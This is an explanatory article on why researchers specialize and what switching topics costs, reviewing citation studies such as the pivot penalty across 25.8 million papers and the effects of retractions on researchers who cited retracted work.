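# Researcher specialization and the cost of switching research topics

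## Why researchers specialize and what changing topic can cost

Researcher specialization is the concentration of a researcher's work on a small number of topics. A researcher who leaves those topics usually incurs a switching cost, which can include lost time, output, impact, standing and contacts. For example, a team might spend two years on one method for studying neural networks, then find in a careful test that it does worse than a simpler method everybody already had. Someone then has to decide what the team's members do next, and a good decision depends on how useful their skills are on other topics.

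A finding like that is a negative result, meaning that a method or theory does not do what its users hoped. A researcher who responds by taking up work unlike their earlier work makes a pivot. Such choices matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its researchers disagree about which methods will work, so each of them is in effect betting on a research agenda, meaning a question together with a favoured method. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, the web of numerical connections that a modern AI system learns from data. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them to reduce its failures. Both involve programming and running experiments on models, but interpretability researchers get good at analysing a network's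 internal workings, while researchers in adversarial training get good at finding failures and correcting them. It is hard to say how much of one skill carries over to the other. Most measurements of the cost of switching come from older sciences, which have decades of papers to count.

### Returns to skill and the burden of knowledge

The usual arguments for specializing are of two kinds, which Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, calls cognitive and social. The cognitive argument is that researchers who stay with a topic learn its literature, open disputes and gaps, and can tell when a result is new. The social argument is that they and others who work on the topic get to know one another through small conferences, comments on drafts and joint projects. Sociologists call such a group an invisible college. Leahey (2007), whose work Alnor reviews, found that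 more specialized sociologists published more and earned more, but a later study by Leahey and colleagues found that they had worse prospects of promotion.

Specialization appears to bring a large reward in citations. De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, followed 29,197 biomedical researchers through three-year windows of their careers. When a researcher's specialization rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread, here across all the researchers), each of their papers received about 25% more citations. The gain reached 75% early in a career and shrank with age, but never became a loss.

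Alnor argues that the benefit comes from experience, which is easy to confuse with specialization. A postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplantation is fully specialized, while a professor with 25 papers on it out of 50 is less specialized but knows far more about it. In nearly a million biomedical publications, Alnor found that a team's experience with a paper's topic was much more strongly associated with high citation impact than its specialization was. Researchers who switch topics keep what they learned from their earlier work. They can specialize in the new topic immediately by working on nothing else, but they will need years to become experienced in it.

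The best-known explanation for why researchers specialize instead of learning several fields is the "burden of knowledge". In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) starts from the fact that newcomers have to learn what came before them in order to add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer or learn a narrower slice. If they learn a narrower slice, each person can do less alone, and teams grow because problems that span several slices need several people. Using a large dataset on inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialization and teamwork all rose over time. When he compared fields, inventors in deeper areas of knowledge were more specialized and worked more in teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. People in deep fields seem to have coped by specializing more, not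 by studying for longer.

More recent figures support the claim about teams. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022, while the range of topics within a single paper shrank slightly. The claim about individuals has less support, because established researchers' own range of topics barely changed and, if anything, widened. Twelve years may be too short to show a slow trend, though. Nee and colleagues also found that researchers with more earlier work in a paper's subfield got more citations for the paper, about 8% more per standard deviation on a score that adjusts for field, whereas breadth had no clear effect.

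Nee and colleagues found no systematic change after 2022 to suggest that generative AI has made it easier to change topic, even though a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar literature or write code in an unfamiliar language. They also found no clear difference between subfields that had used AI heavily beforehand and those that had not. Their data end in 2025, and a paper comes out months or years after its authors learned what they needed for it, so this is weak evidence about the newest tools.

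If Jones is right, switching topics gets harder as a field matures, because a narrow specialist knows less of the next topic and there is more of it to learn. Working in a team is the main way to reduce the difficulty, since a newcomer can rely on colleagues who already have the missing knowledge instead of learning it all.

### Four costs of a switch

Retraining is the drawback of changing topic that people think of first. An interpretability researcher who moves to adversarial training has to read a new literature, learn new tools and make beginner's mistakes, and for some months little of this work leads to a paper. Citation counts don't measure retraining. A gap between publications can suggest it, but gaps have many other causes, such as illness, a new child or a hard experiment.

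Changing topic can also reduce a researcher's output, even after retraining ends, because newcomers work more slowly and leave unfinished projects behind. Counting papers reveals this drop, but average citations per paper may not. A researcher who goes from four papers a year to two, with each paper still receiving thirty citations, has the same average impact but half the output.

Citations are best suited to measuring the impact of individual works. One such measure is the pivot penalty, the fall in a work's impact as its author moves further from their earlier work. Because citations accumulate slowly and some fields cite far more than others, a fair comparison is between papers from the same field and year.

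Researchers who change topic can also lose standing and contacts. Horlings and Gurney (2012), in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, point out that a reputation needs a community of peers who work on similar problems and can recognize an achievement. A researcher who leaves that community leaves behind the people who read their drafts, shared equipment and thought of them when a job came up. Citation counts reflect some of this loss, but they also reflect the quality of the work. De Rassenfosse and colleagues assume that a citation reflects what the citing author thinks of both the paper and the person who wrote it. A newcomer's paper may therefore draw few citations because it is weaker or because the new field does not know the author, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

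The evidence on all four costs has a further gap because citation studies follow people who go on publishing. They miss the researchers who lost the most, those whose research careers ended because of a failed switch. The biomedical researchers in the study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues had each published at least 100 papers. Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, followed 2,094 high-energy physicists and kept only those with at least five papers in 2000–2009 and five more in 2015–2019.

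Citations also don't measure how attached researchers are to a topic. Many base their researcher identity, their view of what kind of researcher they are, on a particular theory or method. This attachment can keep them from switching topics even when all four costs are small.

### Exploiting what one knows, or exploring

Specialists face a version of a problem that the organization theorist James March described for firms and other organizations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation, which is using and refining what one already knows, competes for time and money with exploration, the search for something new. An organization that only explores collects half-developed ideas and gets good at nothing, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

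March thought the natural drift is toward the second failure. The gains from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, come later and more often go to somebody else. Practice also makes an activity more rewarding, which leads to more practice. As an invented example, suppose that results equal the promise of a method times a team's skill at it. An old method with a promise of 5 and a skill of 0.8 yields 4, while a new method with a promise of 10 and a beginner's skill of 0.3 yields 3. A team that looks at this year's results stays with the old method and gets still better at it, although the new one would yield 8 if the team's skill at it were also 0.8.

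March also simulated how an organization learns. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 either-or facts. Fifty members start with random beliefs about them, and the organization has a shared code of accepted beliefs, which starts out blank. In every round, the members' beliefs move towards the code, and the code moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of them false. The final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it, because members who conform at once no longer have different beliefs for the code to learn from. This is a toy model, but it might apply to a research field where every newcomer takes up the favoured method in the first month.

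Few scientists face a choice between staying with a topic and leaving it entirely. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued in 1978 that scientists work on a set of problems at once and change the set gradually. As Gautheron summarizes the argument, they may add a problem, replace one with another, or let one lapse while they continue with the rest. The skills and contacts they keep remain useful while they start on something new. Gautheron also distinguishes between ways of changing topic by what happens to a researcher's knowledge. Researchers can apply what they know to a new purpose, which takes little effort, add new knowledge to it, which takes learning, or drop one interest for another and carry little across, which wastes the most.

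Later counts mostly agree with Gieryn. Aleta and colleagues, whose results Gautheron reports, traced 103,246 physicists over 26 years and found that most had gradually moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, often without leaving their general area. *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) describes the size of the change over a career as following an exponential distribution, in which larger changes are rapidly rarer. In a sample of 43 condensed matter physicists, Horlings and Gurney found that the typical scientist ran several lines of research in parallel. The physicists' doctoral topics often had no connection to their later work. As postdocs they tried various problems and dropped the ones that yielded little, and as professors their research became more settled.

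A negative result can force researchers into an abrupt and badly timed change of topic. A physicist who lets one of four problems lapse still has three to work on, but a team hired to work on a single method may have nothing left if that method fails. Figures for gradual, voluntary changes of topic could well understate what the team's members stand to lose.

### The selection effect

A second reason to be careful with such figures is that people who switch often differ from people who stay even before they switch. A gap that arises from these earlier differences is a selection effect.

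Suppose five researchers have projects that are going well, and each publishes four papers a year and keeps the same topic. Another five are stuck on hard problems. Each of them publishes two papers a year, then switches topic and goes on publishing two. Switching has not changed their output, but anyone who compares them with the five who stayed will conclude that it lowered output by two papers a year.

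Poor output probably causes some researchers to switch topics, rather than resulting from the switch. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first twelve years of their careers, and more later on. One explanation it offers for the early pattern is that people leave an area because it is uninteresting or too hard to make progress in. In that case, their poor output led them to switch.

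Selection can also make switching look more beneficial than it is. Besides their result on specialization, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found that researchers who made larger changes of direction had higher impact in the following period. They do not interpret this as cause and effect, and suggest that successful researchers are good at spotting topics that are about to do well.

One remedy is to compare each researcher's output before and after the switch. In the example, each mover published two papers a year both before and after, so the false loss disappears. De Rassenfosse and colleagues used this method to arrive at their 25% figure. It removes the effect of traits that stay the same, such as talent or training, but not of things that change around the time of the switch. If a researcher who normally publishes four papers a year has one bad year with two, leaves the topic because of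 it, and then returns to four, a comparison with the bad year makes it look as if the switch doubled their output.

A better remedy, when one is available, is to study an outside shock, an event that researchers did not choose and that affected some of them more than others. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly released a large body of mathematics that had been hidden from the West. After 1990, teams grew more in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong than in those where they had been weak, as the burden of knowledge predicts. Western mathematicians had not chosen their subfields expecting the Soviet Union to fall, so the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of person who worked in each. The comparison still assumes that the two groups of subfields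 would have developed alike without the collapse.

According to Alnor's summary, Teodoridis and colleagues (2019) used the same event to compare specialist and generalist mathematicians. Generalists did better than specialists before the collapse and worse after it, which led the team to conclude that specialization is an advantage when a field is moving fast. This may not hold for a negative result, because the Soviet papers gave specialists more to build on, while a negative result takes away part of what they had.

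## 26 million papers: how impact falls as researchers move further

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the loss of impact across most of science. They gave each of 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 a pivot size, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the paper departs from its authors' earlier work. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year, so the average hit rate is about 5%. The hit rate was 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% for those with the largest. They found a similar pivot penalty in 1.72 million US patents.

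### Measuring how far a paper has moved

Pivot size compares two sets of references. One comes from the papers an author published in the previous three years, the other from the new paper. Each becomes a list of shares, one for every journal. If 8 of an author's last 10 references were to the same journal, that journal's share is 0.8. With *a* for the earlier shares and *b* for the new ones,

pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

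Multiplying the two shares for each journal and adding the results gives *a* · *b*. The length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The fraction, known as cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

An author's earlier references might be split across three journals in the shares (0.8, 0.2, 0). A new paper with the shares (0, 0.5, 0.5) overlaps with them only in the second journal, so *a* · *b* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The vectors' lengths are about 0.82 and 0.71, so the similarity is about 0.17 and the pivot size is about 0.83. If the new paper's shares were (0.7, 0.3, 0), its pivot size would be about 0.01.

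Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another had worked on immunity to HIV and influenza and scored 0.51 for a paper on a vaccine. A third had written about crime statistics and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the pandemic.

Hill and colleagues describe the last of these as a jump from unrelated topics, although the same author had recently published on viral processes in networks and on a statistical technique for events that trigger further events. That work sounds like useful preparation for modelling an epidemic. Pivot size measures change in the literature a researcher draws on, so someone who applies familiar methods to a new subject can score close to 1.

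The measure is also less reliable in computing. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so computer scientists can appear to pivot when they have only cited this year's conference instead of last year's. Larger pivots were associated with higher impact in ten of the 153 fields, and Hill and colleagues suspect that this problem distorts the results for two of them, distributed computing and computer hardware. Those ten fields contain only 0.18% of the papers, and the larger computing fields show the usual penalty. But machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so their pivot sizes are less reliable than those of biologists.

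A database could also create false pivots by merging two people with the same name. Hill and colleagues checked ten authors with pivots above 0.95 against CVs and online profiles. All ten distant papers were theirs, as were at least 96% of the 158 papers checked.

### The size of the penalty

The fall also appears in measures that don't use a cutoff for hit papers. Papers with the smallest pivots drew about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest drew about 55% fewer. The average citation percentile was 58 for the smallest pivots and 36 for the largest.

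Most researchers who change topic move less far than this. Average pivot size was about 0.5 when researchers stayed in their broad field and rose to about 0.7 when they published in a new one (the database has 22, such as physics or economics). Hill and colleagues estimate that in recent years this rise was accompanied by a drop in the hit rate of about 2 percentage points, which is a 40% reduction in the chance of a hit.

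Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest. The small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely to rank among the highest-impact papers, using cut-offs from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the gap was wider at the stricter cut-offs. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that distant moves produce many failures but a few enormous successes, because large pivots would then do relatively well at the very top.

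These figures leave out papers that never reached a journal. To capture some of them, Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before publication) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots came out in a journal or similar venue within five years. Preprints with the largest pivots did so about 35% less often. If an unpublished paper cannot be a hit, a hit rate of 2.2% among published papers becomes about 1.4% among all finished papers. Hill and colleagues describe this correction as a two-thirds reduction in their supplement, but their formula gives about one-third. This count also omits projects that researchers gave up before writing anything.

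Among patents, impact fell with pivot size in 91% of 127 technology classes. A patent's value can also be measured without citations, by how much a company's share price moves on the day it receives the patent. By this measure, among about 800,000 patents of listed companies, those further from their inventors' earlier work were worth substantially less.

The penalty has grown steeper over the past five decades in 88% of scientific fields and 76% of patent classes, as the burden of knowledge theory predicts. (Benjamin Jones, who proposed the theory, co-wrote the article.) Another possible explanation is that journals have multiplied and become narrower, since finer categories make the penalty look larger, at least for patents. However, the penalty for patents steepened at every level of detail, from 9 broad sections to more than 210,000 narrow groups, so finer categories are unlikely to explain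 the whole increase.

### Different papers by the same researcher

The 7.4% and 2.2% figures cover different people as well as different papers. If weaker researchers pivot more, part of the gap between them is a selection effect. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher.

The penalty shrank but did not disappear. Relative to a researcher's usual hit rate, the smallest pivots were about 2.1 percentage points higher and the largest about 1.8 points lower. That makes a gap of 3.9 points, against 5.2 in the raw figures. (These have to be percentage points. A change of 2.1 *percent* in a hit rate of 5% would be a tenth of a point, far too little to match the regressions in the same study.)

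In those regressions, a move from a pivot size of 0 to one of 1 lowered the hit rate by 7.8 points among papers from 2010, and by 5.3 points when researchers were compared only with themselves. In another sample, limited to researchers with several papers in the same journal between 2005 and 2010, the same adjustment reduced the penalty from 7.5 points to 4.1. By these estimates, between a third and nearly half of the raw penalty reflects differences between the researchers who pivot and those who don't.

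The remaining fall in impact could still have causes other than the move. A paper far from someone's usual work may be a side project that got little of their time, or a colleague's project to which they contributed some data. Alnor, whose study of biomedical teams also relies on publication records, warns that listed authors have not always contributed much to a paper. To better isolate the effect of moving, Hill and colleagues also followed researchers who had cited work that was later retracted. The retractions gave these researchers a reason to move that they had not chosen.

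### Why distant papers do worse

Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the audience is roughly constant, to see how much of the penalty comes from readers not knowing the author. The penalty was 3.1 points, 26% smaller than the 4.1 points in the ordinary comparison of a researcher's papers. Reputation and readership may therefore explain about a quarter of the penalty.

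That quarter is only a rough estimate of reputation's part. It could be smaller, because better papers tend to get into better journals, so holding the journal constant also removes some real differences in quality. It could also be larger, because a journal like *Nature* has many audiences, and a biologist's name means little to physicists who read it. The share-price evidence favours a smaller part, since investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known in a technology. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) adds that applicants to doctoral programmes face a pivot penalty before they have a reputation to lose.

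Both younger and older researchers lose impact when they pivot, but it is unclear which group loses more. Hill and colleagues looked at authors who had each published exactly five papers in the previous three years, and again compared every author with themselves. The penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine and 3.1 points from year ten on, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true penalties could be equal. A comparison across different people showed the reverse, with the penalty growing by about 0.1 points for each year of a career. Hill and colleagues call that growth small, though over twenty years it would add a third to the starting penalty of 6.4 points.

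Working with others did not remove the penalty either. Among papers from 2020, those by larger teams and those by teams with new co-authors had higher expected impact overall. Hill and colleagues estimated this from the journal's past hit rate, because the papers were too recent to have many citations. But expected impact still fell as pivot size rose, both for large and small teams and for teams with and without new co-authors. The same was true whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant.

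This result may be consistent with the idea that newcomers can rely on colleagues for what they don't know, although it seems to contradict it. Hill and colleagues assign each paper the average pivot size of its authors. If a newcomer with a pivot size of 0.9 joins four people who have worked on the topic for years and score 0.2 each, the average is 0.34, so the paper counts as a fairly small pivot. The average is high only when most of the team has moved. The comparison of teams is therefore evidence against sending five people into a new topic together, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one of them joins an established group.

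Alnor's results on experience fit this reading, because the study adds up the past work of all team members. One of its analyses compares papers that the same team published in the same year, some on topics the team knew well and some not. When a team's experience with a topic was one standard deviation above the average instead of one below, the paper had 109% higher odds of being among the 5% most cited. The same difference in specialization raised the odds by 50%. A paper on an unfamiliar topic is therefore at a disadvantage even compared with the same team's other papers from that year.

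Hill and colleagues also considered whether papers far from a researcher's earlier work are too strange for their readers. They used an existing method that measures, for every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, whether other papers cite the two together more or less often than chance would predict. A paper counts as novel if its least usual pairs are rarer than chance, and as conventional if its typical pair is common. Earlier research using this method had found that high-impact papers tend to be both, building on familiar combinations and adding a few new ones. Papers with large pivots had plenty of new combinations but lacked the familiar ones.

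The regressions give little support for the idea that this missing base causes the penalty, or that a newcomer could avoid it by citing the standard works. Among papers of middling conventionality, a full pivot lowered the hit rate by 10.1 points, and by 9.8 points after adjustment for both novelty and conventionality. Even among the 2% of papers closest to the median in conventionality, the penalty was about 10 points. An unusual reference list looks more like a symptom of unfamiliarity with a field than the reason for low impact. Most of the penalty probably arises because newcomers know less about the topic, though Hill and colleagues reach this conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives.

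### An evaluator's objections

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the anonymous evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but was concerned that rewards for a pivot might arrive late, that journals' preferences might have changed, that fields might be a better unit than journals, and that the benefits of pivoting had received too little attention. RePEc, a catalogue of economics research, lists authors' replies to several other Unjournal evaluations but none to this one.

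Two checks in the published article bear on the objections. Hill and colleagues recalculated pivot size using 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Under this coarser measure, only 5% of papers have a pivot size above 0.5, yet impact still falls as pivots grow. They also counted citations over two, five and ten years and found a similar penalty each time, so slow recognition of the distant papers themselves does not explain it.

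The point about journals' preferences is harder to settle. If editors have become less willing to take work from outsiders, that would help explain why preprints far from a researcher's earlier work so often go unpublished, and perhaps why the penalty has grown. Researchers would still face the penalty, but editors would have to fix it, and extra training for newcomers would help less.

The most serious gap is in measuring the benefits of pivoting. Hill and colleagues judge a move by the paper in which it happens, but a researcher who learns a new topic hopes to write many more papers on it. After three years on the new topic, the comparison no longer includes references from the old one, so the researcher's papers count as small pivots again and any success they have is counted as a benefit of staying on the same topic.

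### Careers that gained from a change of direction

Studies that compare whole phases of a career give a more favourable picture. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, compared the first eight and last eight papers of each of 14,726 physicists with at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They also measured change of direction as one minus a cosine similarity, but between the shares of 67 areas of physics in the two sets of papers. The further physicists had moved, the more likely their later papers were to draw more citations than their early ones, and the larger the average gain. This held after adjusting for the normal number of citations in each area, so moves into fashionable fields don't explain it. Physicists who moved further also didn't publish faster or slower than before, after allowing for the number of papers in each career.

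The correlation between direction change and the chance of a gain was 0.78, and it reached 0.92 when the two sets of papers were consecutive. Both figures describe averages for groups of physicists who had moved about equally far. Averaging hides most of the variation between individuals, so the distance one physicist moves may be a poor guide to what they gain.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the 2019 study by Zeng and colleagues, used the same physics journals and seems to show the opposite. The most cited tenth of scientists switched topics less overall than the others did. Zeng and colleagues grouped each scientist's papers into topics by shared references and counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers were on different topics.

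Yu and colleagues explain the disagreement with two imaginary scientists who each write 16 papers. One writes eight on topic A and then eight on topic B, while the other alternates between the two topics. The table adds Hill and colleagues' pivot size for each career, assuming that the topics share no journals.

| Measure | Eight papers on A, then eight on B | A and B in alternation |
|---|---|---|
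| Direction change (Yu and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |
| Share of consecutive papers that switch topic (Zeng and colleagues) | 1 in 15 | 15 in 15 |
| Pivot size (Hill and colleagues) | 1 for the first paper on B, then falling to 0 as papers on A drop out of the three-year window | about 0.3 for each paper, once the earlier work is half A and half B |

So a scientist can make the largest possible change of direction while rarely switching topics. In the physics data, the size of the change and the frequency of switching were unrelated. A career can also show both a pivot penalty and a gain from the same move. Suppose the first scientist's papers on A get 10 citations each, the first two on B get 4 each, and the other six get 14 each. Citations drop steeply at first, but the papers on B average 11.5, more than the papers on A.

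Other findings fit this pattern of one move followed by a long stay. Among biomedical researchers, de Rassenfosse and colleagues linked higher impact to specializing within a period and to changing direction between periods. In a 2015 study of computer scientists that Alnor summarizes, Chakraborty and colleagues found that those with the most impact had covered diverse topics over their careers but concentrated on one or two fields at a time. If this pattern holds, the worst plan is to work on several unrelated topics at once or to leave each new topic before becoming good at it.

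But nobody in these studies tracked the same researchers through both the drop and the later gain, and the gain could have a less encouraging explanation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out physicists whose moves failed, and that they cannot distinguish a physicist who brought a useful skill to a new problem from one who left because the old area was in decline. In the second case, that decline may also explain why the early papers drew few citations, and almost any new topic would have looked like an improvement.

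The choice of what to count also matters. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists to find which scientists remained innovative. They measured how quickly a scientist's number of fields, *F*, grows with the number of publications, *N*, by fitting the curve *F* ~ *N*^β. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, β was 0.72, so each doubling of his publications multiplied his number of fields by about 1.65. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, β was 0.23, which gives a factor of only 1.17.

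Lin and colleagues then looked at disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. Disruptive papers became rarer with age for everyone. But the quarter of scientists with the highest β produced them more often at every stage than the specialists in the lowest quarter, and late in their careers they still produced them about as often as the specialists had at the start. A disruptive paper need not be highly cited, so this result is compatible with a pivot penalty in citations.

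The scientists with the highest β also published substantially fewer papers a year throughout their careers. Yu and colleagues found no such loss of output, but they compared physicists' output with their own earlier output, whereas Lin and colleagues compared different scientists with one another. Scientists who range widely may always have been slower to publish, whatever their topic. The high-β scientists also wrote a larger share of their papers alone, which could account for some of the difference. The comparison covers only the 87,419 scientists whose careers had lasted at least 40 years, so it also leaves out failed moves that ended a career before then.

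## Researchers whose sources were retracted

Journals retract a paper when they conclude that readers should not rely on it, or that its authors broke the rules of publishing. For other researchers who were building on it in good faith, the retraction is a shock they did not cause. Hill and colleagues used thousands of retractions to study whether researchers move further from their earlier work after a source is retracted, and how well their later papers do.

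### What happened after a retraction

Hill and colleagues matched a public list of retractions to their publication database and found 13,455 retracted papers from 1975 to 2020. The affected group was 164,988 researchers who had cited one of these papers before the year of its retraction, including 18,505 who had cited it at least twice. The study left out anyone who had written a retracted paper, because a retraction can harm them directly. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published about as much. A new study could use many more retractions, since the total had passed 60,000 by January 2025 (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*).

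The study used difference-in-differences to compare researchers who had cited a retracted paper with those who had not, before and after each retraction. This method subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose the hit rate fell from 6% to 5% among researchers who had cited a retracted paper, and from 6% to 5.5% among the others. The estimated effect of the retraction would be a fall of half a percentage point, on the assumption that the other half would have happened anyway.

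Relative to the comparison group, the affected researchers' pivot size (how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.025. Their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points; the average across all papers is about 5%. Among researchers who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

These moves are small. Pivot size usually rises by about 0.2 when a researcher publishes in a new broad field, so an average rise of 0.025 could mean that one researcher in eight changed field and the rest carried on as before. It could equally mean that they all shifted slightly.

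Hill and colleagues also did a much smaller study of researchers who had cited work that failed to replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three journals' 2008 issues. It had picked the studies more or less at random rather than on suspicion. By Hill and colleagues' count, 64 of the attempts did not reproduce the original result. Among the 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of those 64 studies, pivot size rose by 0.014 and hit rate fell by 1.5 points, again relative to a comparison group. With so few people, the estimated fall in hit rate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.3 to 2.7 points.

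### A bigger fall than the moves predict

The moves were too small for the pivot penalty to explain most of the fall in hit rate. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the hit rate fell by about 4.1 points across the whole scale of pivot size. A rise of 0.025 is a fortieth of the scale, so it should lower the hit rate by about 0.1 points (4.1 × 0.025), a quarter of the 0.4-point fall observed. Their steeper estimate of 5.3 points, from papers published in 2010, raises the share only to a third. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for each group with the 4.1 figure.

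| Affected researchers | Number | Rise in pivot size | Fall in hit rate (points) | Fall predicted from the move (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | 0.037 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Repeatedly cited a study that failed to replicate | 843 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

One possible reason is that forced moves set researchers back more than chosen ones. A researcher who chooses to move can wait for a topic where their skills are useful, but one whose source is retracted may have to abandon half-finished projects and take up whatever topic is nearest. Most of the moves behind the 4.1 figure were presumably voluntary, so it could be far too low for forced moves.

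The other main possibility is that the retraction damaged the researchers' work in ways unrelated to changing topics. Readers may have lost interest in the whole area, or the researchers may have wasted a year trying to extend a false result. In that case, researchers who stayed on the topic would have lost impact too.

The distinction also matters for Hill and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimate. This method uses an outside event, here the retraction, to estimate the effect of something the event changed, here pivot size. In its simplest form, it divides the change in the outcome by the change in pivot size. A fall of 0.4 points divided by a rise of 0.025 gives a penalty of 16 points for a full pivot. The regressions give 16.4 points, or 19.1 for repeat citers. That is about four times the penalty found by comparing each researcher's own papers.

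This division is valid only if the retraction lowers impact solely by making researchers move. Suppose that 0.3 of the 0.4 points came from readers' loss of interest in the area. The move would then account for only 0.1 points, and dividing that by 0.025 gives 4 points, almost exactly the ordinary penalty. The instrumental-variable estimate would be four times the true effect of moving because it would also include the effect of readers' loss of interest.

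These estimates are suspiciously large. A researcher with an average hit rate of 5% can't lose 16 percentage points, so the figure makes sense at most as a rate for small moves. In the psychology data, the same method gives a fall of about 112 points for a full pivot, which is impossible. Either something besides moving lowered these researchers' impact, or the estimate is mostly noise.

Errors in measuring pivot size might also explain part of the gap, since random error in a measure weakens its apparent link with other variables. The true penalty for moving would then be larger than 4.1 points. But for error alone to explain the fourfold gap, it would have to make up three-quarters of the variation in pivot size among one researcher's papers, which seems too high.

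### Neighbouring papers lose citations too

Researchers can look for the other kind of damage in papers published before a retraction. A published paper's topic is fixed, so if it loses citations after the retraction, its author's change of direction isn't the reason. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, studied such papers in biomedicine. They started from 1,104 articles published by 2007 and retracted by 2009, and used the "related articles" feature of PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to find others on the same narrow topics. The feature relies heavily on subject keywords that professional indexers assign. They excluded papers that shared an author with the retracted one, and compared the rest with the articles printed just before and after them in the same journal issue.

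After a retraction, the related papers received 5.7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers. Citations to the retracted papers fell by 69%. The decline among related papers began only after the retraction, so it is unlikely that these topics were already losing attention. Ten years later, the decline had not reversed.

Azoulay and colleagues found that when retracted results were clearly invalid, related papers that had cited them lost 14.8% of their citations. Researchers who wrote such papers are the kind Hill and colleagues counted as affected. Citations to older papers that the retracted work had cited rose 6.1%, perhaps because researchers who stayed on the topic went back to the last results they could trust.

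New research on the topics shrank as well. In the regressions, the number of new related papers fell by about 27% relative to comparison topics, and the number of grants from the US National Institutes of Health by about 68%. The second figure is probably too high, because Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a related paper within three years. They would have missed grants whose holders kept the money but switched topics. Still, fewer new papers on a topic mean fewer papers that could cite the researchers who remain, which would lower their impact even if their work was as good as before.

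This makes the second explanation for Hill and colleagues' results more plausible, though it doesn't rule out the first. Azoulay and colleagues tracked topics and could not tell where the researchers who left had gone. It would help to check whether researchers who cited the retracted paper and stayed on the topic also lost impact. Even then, a selection effect could skew the result, because those who stayed may have depended least on the retracted paper.

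The decline in related papers also biases the measurement, in the opposite direction from the bias in the instrumental-variable estimate. Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers from before and after the retraction. If the earlier papers lose citations too, the starting point is lower and the fall looks smaller than it was. They reduced this problem by counting only the citations a paper received in its first two years, because a retraction has less effect on the early citations of papers that were already out. The fall in hit rate then grew from 0.4 points to 0.7, and from 0.7 to 1.1 among repeat citers. If moving lowers the hit rate by about as much on this measure as on the original one, the moves account for only about a seventh of the fall.

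### Honest mistakes and misconduct

Researchers may leave a topic after a retraction because they have learned that there is less to find there, or because they fear for their reputation if they stay. Azoulay and colleagues give an example of each. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, faked spectacular results on transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that the effect he reported was impossible with those materials, so it made sense to leave the topic. In 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the retraction, researchers avoided everything connected with the paper. This delayed a useful discovery until late 2007, when a Harvard group showed that some of the paper's lesser claims had pointed to another way of making such cells.

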